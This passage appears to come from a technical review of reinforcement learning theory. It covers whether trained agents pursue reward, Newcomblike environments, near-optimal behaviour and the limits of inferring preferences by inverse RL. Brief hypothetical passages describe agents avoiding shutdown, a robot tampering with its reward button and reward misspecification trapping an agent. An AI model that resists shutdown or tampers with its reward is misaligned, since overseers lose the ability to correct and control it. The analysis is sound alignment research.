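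Ngo's other objection was that training may not give an agent the goal that its reward function describes. For example, an agent might learn to follow rules but never to plan towards an outcome. We would then learn little about the agents that training produces by counting reward functions. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He still considers the theorems informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning.

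### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. Many researchers had instead assumed that training with rewards tends to produce what he calls reward optimizers, agents that would reliably choose getting reward without completing their task over completing the task without reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot succeeds by recognising rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens the computations behind those actions. The robot may later realise that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed, and pressing it would not put rubbish in the bin. A robot that had come to care about binning rubbish would have a reason to leave the button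 alone, because pressing it might change what the robot cares about.

Turner argues that although training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours agents that want red objects as much as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but most human desires are about other things.

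Some learning methods provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to try every action in every state again and again. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so designers do not train robots that way.

The argument has limits, several of which Turner states himself. In a note added in 2023, he restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. This excludes agents like DQN, which pick the action with the highest predicted reward. Training on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets may also favour reward-seeking, because reward may be the only thing they have in common. Some people care strongly about pleasure for its own sake, and Turner regards this as the best remaining evidence that training can produce reward optimizers. He did not analyse training that starts from a language model with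 many existing concepts, which is how developers now train reasoning models.

One of the first commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* agrees that trained policies probably don't optimise anything exactly, but points out that developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. This objection has some force, because if training rewards an agent for something other than doing the task, it will strengthen whatever earned the reward, including tampering. Turner shows that training with rewards need not produce an agent whose goal is reward, but he doesn't establish how often it does.

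Applying the power-seeking theorems to real agents requires finding out which goals training produces. If those goals concern lasting outcomes in the world, an agent may still have good reasons to avoid shutdown. The number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about how likely training is to produce such goals.

### When the environment responds to the policy

All these theorems, and the usual proof that Q-learning converges, assume that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and gives the example of self-driving cars. If the cars switched at random between cautious and aggressive driving each day, other drivers would not know which to expect, and caution would look like the better choice. But if the cars always drove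 cautiously, other drivers would learn that they give way and cut in front of them more often, so caution would lose some of its benefits.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has already decided whether to fill the closed box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the closed box contains 10 or nothing, and the open box always contains 5. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. The action values are then:

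- Closed box only: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more whatever p is, so an agent that learns these values takes both boxes more and more often. But the average reward of the whole policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest when p = 1, so the agent ends up with 5 when it could have had 10. Its final estimates, 0 for the closed box alone and 5 for both boxes, are exactly right for the policy it has reached, so more data or a better critic would not help.

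Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent that chooses actions by their estimated values settles on a policy, every action it takes in the states it keeps visiting must be best given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The theorem assumes that, in the long run, the agent chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, and that these estimates become accurate once the policy settles. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, but it need not be optimal, and the agent may never find it.

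In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo is worth 10p. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average.

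An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time cannot choose between two actions with equal probability. While it prefers Damascus, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo is worth 9. Once its estimates reflect this, it switches to Aleppo, the values swap, and it eventually switches back. Whichever city it prefers, it earns only 1.8 on average. If it explores less and less, its policy never settles.

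Agents can do better if they choose higher-valued actions more often and slowly reduce the randomness in their choices. Bell and colleagues simulated such agents in a variant where the agent still receives 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo, and the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agents reliably found this policy if they reduced the randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct another problem, with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and any small departure from it tends to grow. They prove that agents of this kind almost surely never settle on that policy.

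One remedy is to learn a value for each whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that compared the average reward of different policies would find that always taking only the closed box earns the most. Bell and colleagues mention research on learning such values but are unsure how practical the approach is, since there are many more policies than actions.

### Near-optimal value, different behaviour

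Exact agents are still worth studying because their behaviour depends only on the environment and the goal, while a real agent's also depends on its algorithm, its training and its errors. Everitt and colleagues add that perfect rationality may be the limit agents approach as they become more intelligent. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a method converges to a rule with some tendency, it will usually show the same tendency after a finite time. Value iteration in harvest-or-invest fits this conjecture, since it picks the right action from the third sweep on.

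An agent can come close to the optimal value without acting like an optimal agent. It has to act optimally only where doing otherwise would lose more value than it is allowed to lose. In harvest-or-invest, harvesting once before investing loses 0.8, so every policy with a loss below 0.8 must invest immediately. An agent with a permitted loss of 1 could harvest once first.

The same test shows how much of the Pac-Man result holds for an agent that may choose any outcome whose value is within ε of the best. Suppose the values of death, the cherry and the apple are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

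| Permitted loss ε | Agent must survive | Agent must die | Agent may do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

A theorem about optimal agents is a fair guide to a real agent that can fall only slightly short of the optimal value, but it leaves the agent's behaviour mostly open if the shortfall can be large. A theorem that shows only how often survival is the best option can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure how much better survival is than the alternatives.

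With discounting, a near-optimality guarantee constrains an agent's behaviour least in the distant future. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.9, and its operators plan to switch it off after 44 steps. An optimal agent would prevent this if it could do so without losing reward. But shutdown would reduce the agent's value by only 0.097, so an agent guaranteed only to be within 0.1 of optimal might do nothing. The same guarantee permits both this harmless behaviour and that of an agent that works perfectly for 44 steps and then always takes the worst action.

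Greater ability does not necessarily remove such differences, because an agent can be excellent on average and still far from optimal in particular situations. KataGo plays Go better than almost any human, but it has lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat, which an optimal player would not do.

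## Inferring an agent's preferences from imperfect choices

An observer who knows an optimal agent's environment can learn about its goal by watching what it does. But a bounded agent's choices also reflect its errors. An observer who ignores the errors will mistake them for preferences, and behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices by assuming that people choose rationally. They call these revealed preferences, an idea they associate with Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to sequences of decisions. The observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and looks for a reward function that explains the agent's observed policy. Researchers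 use IRL to study animals and to give machines goals that are hard to write down.

Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists three standard models. In the first, the agent is optimal. In the second, it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal value and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. In the third, it maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In all three models, the agent is optimal apart from some randomness.

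An agent's mistakes may not be random. In harvest-or-invest, suppose the agent wants the larger discounted total but looks only two steps ahead. Harvesting then looks slightly better, at 1.9 against 1.8, so the agent harvests at every step, even though investing would give it a larger discounted total.

An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal will conclude that it prefers to harvest. If b is the reward per step in B, harvesting forever is worth 10 and investing is worth 9b, so the observer will infer that b is at most 1.11, although its true value is 2. If the observer instead knows the rewards and wants to infer the discount factor γ, the same behaviour implies that γ is at most 0.5, when it is really 0.9.

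Further observations may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the observer varies the reward for harvesting and finds that the agent starts to invest when this reward falls below 0.947. A perfect planner with γ = 0.474 would switch at the same point, so in this world nobody can distinguish the short-sighted agent from an impatient one. An observer could tell them apart in a richer world, such as one with a reward of 100 five steps away, which the impatient agent values at 2.4 and the short-sighted agent ignores.

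### A patient agent that acts impatiently

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that does not discount the future but cannot see it clearly. The values of events of a given kind have mean μ and variance σᵤ². When an event with true value u is t periods away, the agent's forecast of its value is u plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ²t, which grows in proportion to the delay.

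A rational agent shrinks noisy forecasts towards the average, as in the remedy for the optimizer's curse. Its estimate of the event's value is then, on average,

μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ²

The number α is the noise that each period of delay adds, relative to how much such events really differ. If μ is zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + αt), the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often find in people. The estimates would match ordinary discounting by a constant factor only if the noise grew exponentially with the delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

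With α = 0.1 and μ = 0, a reward of 15 that is ten periods away seems to be worth 7.5 on average, so the agent will usually take an immediate 10 instead. If both rewards are 30 periods further away, the 15 seems to be worth 3 and the 10 seems to be worth 2.5, so the agent will usually choose the 15. The agent changes its mind only because its information about the earlier reward improves, though economists often attribute such reversals to a lack of self-control. It would therefore not pay to commit itself in advance.

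Gabaix and Laibson also give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Potholes do 1 unit of damage on average, with a variance of 1, and her forecast at this distance has an error variance of 9. If this pothole would do 4 units of damage, her average estimate is 1.3. Steering around it is as bad for her as 2 units of damage, so she typically drives into it. She cares about future damage as much as present damage, but she underestimates how much this pothole will do.

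A model can fit an agent's choices well and still misdescribe the agent's preferences. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that the agent has a true discount function and estimates it from the agent's choices. They prove that the estimate will be exactly D(t) and that the fitted model will correctly predict the probability of every choice.

Experience and careful thought should reduce forecasting errors but need not make anyone care more about the future, so their effects can help distinguish poor foresight from true impatience. In an experiment by Alex Imas and others, people who had to wait an hour before dividing up a task had a measured discount rate 16 percentage points lower than people who decided at once. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but they hardly discount when the same choice looks like foraging.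 These results suggest that some apparent impatience is poor foresight, though Gabaix and Laibson accept that people may also be truly impatient.

### Why any behaviour fits any preference

The social scientist's problem is a case of a more general one that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

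Many pairs produce the same policy. Each row of the table explains why an agent in harvest-or-invest always harvests.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 per harvest, 2 per step in B | Looks two steps ahead and picks the best total |
| 1 per harvest, 1 per step in B | Plans perfectly |
| 1 for harvesting, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| −1 per harvest, −2 per step in B | Looks two steps ahead and picks the worst total |
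| Nothing | Always harvests |

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, even if it is one that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so more observations would not help. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

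Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out, and they show that this does not solve the problem. Given any planner and reward function that explain a policy, a few more instructions can compute the policy, and a few more can turn it into an empty explanation, such as "wants nothing and always does this". Empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, so the true one cannot be much shorter than they are. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, as in the fourth row, also takes only a few instructions.

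They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones. It would have to include, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do not prove this, but even if the explanations were equally long, the observer could not use length to choose between them. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short, but choosing that language would require already knowing the true explanation.

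### Which part of the agent is the preference

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz raises a related difficulty in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*. Suppose a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but orders the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar but not as good. Experiments have found many such reversals. They look irrational because a dish the diner will not order should not affect the choice between the other two.

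In one model, the diner has a fixed ranking of dishes but can consult it only through noisy samples. The Xi'an noodles clearly beat a similar dish, which suggests that they rank high. A second model uses the same equations but has no hidden ranking, and the diner's preference is just the tendency to produce such samples.

The two models predict the same choices in every situation but explain the diner's rationality differently. In the first, the diner has consistent preferences and sometimes fails to act on them, while in the second, the diner always acts on their preferences, but those preferences shift with the menu. Someone who wants to help the diner should look for a fixed ranking behind the choices only if the first model is right, because under the second there is none. Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of approximately rational agents has a rival of this kind.

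Decision theory does not settle whether a person's choices come from a fixed ranking or a set of tendencies, because it specifies only what an ideal agent would choose, not how the agent works inside. Preferring the simpler explanation helps only in extreme cases. A fixed ranking best explains choices that are almost perfectly consistent, and a set of tendencies best explains erratic ones. Aronowitz places people somewhere between these extremes.

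### Looking inside the agent

Knowing an agent's internals rules out many explanations that are consistent with its behaviour. Suppose a programmer inspects the harvesting agent's code and finds a two-step search and a table of rewards containing the numbers 1 and 2. The agent then clearly wants something and plans imperfectly. But the code does not determine what counts as wanting. A program that searches for the largest total of 1s and 2s performs the same computation as one that searches for the smallest total of −1s and −2s, and the first description is more natural only by convention.

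Aronowitz accepts that finding an explicit ranking in the brain would count against the model that has no ranking. But failing to find one would prove little, because decision theory does not specify what a ranking would look like in nerve cells.

Both papers conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what reasonable agents are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because observation cannot establish them. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

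### Modelling limited planning explicitly

A more practical approach is to assume a particular kind of bounded planner and infer the rewards under that assumption. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) contrasts IRL, which looks for rewards that make behaviour nearly optimal, with Bayesian inverse planning, which can treat behaviour as the output of a bounded planner. An observer who assumed that the harvesting agent used a two-step search could again consider a reward of 2 in B.

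Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a method of this kind on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps, and a critic estimates the rewards that come later. The method also estimates how far ahead people look in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

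| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Planning depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves the predictions. But direct imitation predicts best without inferring any goal, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a method has found what people want. The foresight assumption changes the inferred rewards little compared with standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The correlation between the two sets of rewards is about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not much below the correlation between two runs of the same method.

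### How wrong the assumptions can be

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, and Skalse and Abate find that the effect on the inferred rewards depends on the kind of error. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses X over Y 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that X is worth 2 more than Y, and one who assumes β = 2 infers that it is worth 1 more. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

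If the observer needs exactly the right ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates no other kind of error, and the assumption of optimality tolerates none at all. Even if the observer can accept a small error in the rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models guarantees that a small error in the policy will keep the error in the rewards small. For example, an agent that chooses X 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like one that chooses it 49% of the time, but the Boltzmann model assigns them opposite preferences.

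Even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. One example is potential shaping, which assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the rewards along a path are discounted and summed, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that term, so the best policy stays the same.

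In harvest-or-invest, setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −100 changes the reward for investing from 0 to −90 and the reward in B from 2 to 12. With γ = 0.9, B is now worth 120, but investing is still worth −90 + 0.9 × 120 = 18. An observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which rewards are the true ones, and at this discount factor the difference is harmless.

Suppose the agent's discount factor is really 0.89. The agent still invests, because under its true rewards investing is worth 16.2 and harvesting 9.1. An observer who assumes 0.9 might infer the shaped rewards instead, since they explain the choice equally well. But at 0.89 the shaped rewards make investing worth only 7.1, so an assistant that used them with the correct discount factor would harvest. Errors in the transition probabilities can cause similar mistakes.

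The same ambiguity makes it risky to use inferred rewards in a new environment, even if the behavioural model is correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent that acts on an internal model of the world might do in an unfamiliar environment. These bounds limit how precisely anyone can predict the agent from its behaviour alone.

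### When a reward function includes estimates of value

People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who orders vegetables may like the taste, or may dislike it but want to stay healthy. An assistant that treats every choice as a sign of immediate reward will confuse reward with value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that confusing them even slightly can lead to the worst possible result.

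Their model has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There the agent can stay, or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. From the goal it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move, which earns

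ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97 per step. The intermediate state has a negative reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. The last column of the table shows a reward function that is 95% true reward and 5% value. Values are relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
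| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

Under the mixed rewards, always moving earns about 1.02 per step, because the agent spends most of its time trying to leave the common state. Staying in the intermediate state earns 3.90 per step, so an agent that maximises the mixed reward stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average. With these numbers, a share of value just above 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

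A common way to learn rewards from human feedback can produce such mixtures. A person compares two short sequences of events, and the learning method assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. If the person also considers where each sequence leads, the method counts future rewards as present ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the person compares single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. Longer sequences give a mixture. This can happen even if the person makes no mistake about the future, since the proof assumes that their value estimates are exactly right.

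The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of this kind. They do point to a similar failure in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely return to the most rewarding states but can easily remain in a state that merely leads to them.

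Potential shaping is a safer way to include value estimates in a reward function, because it rewards changes in value instead of high value. In the three-state world, without discounting, the agent would receive an extra 97.06 for reaching the intermediate state, nothing for staying there, 1.97 for moving on to the goal, and −99.03 for returning to the start. These sum to zero over each round, so the agent gains nothing by waiting next to the goal.
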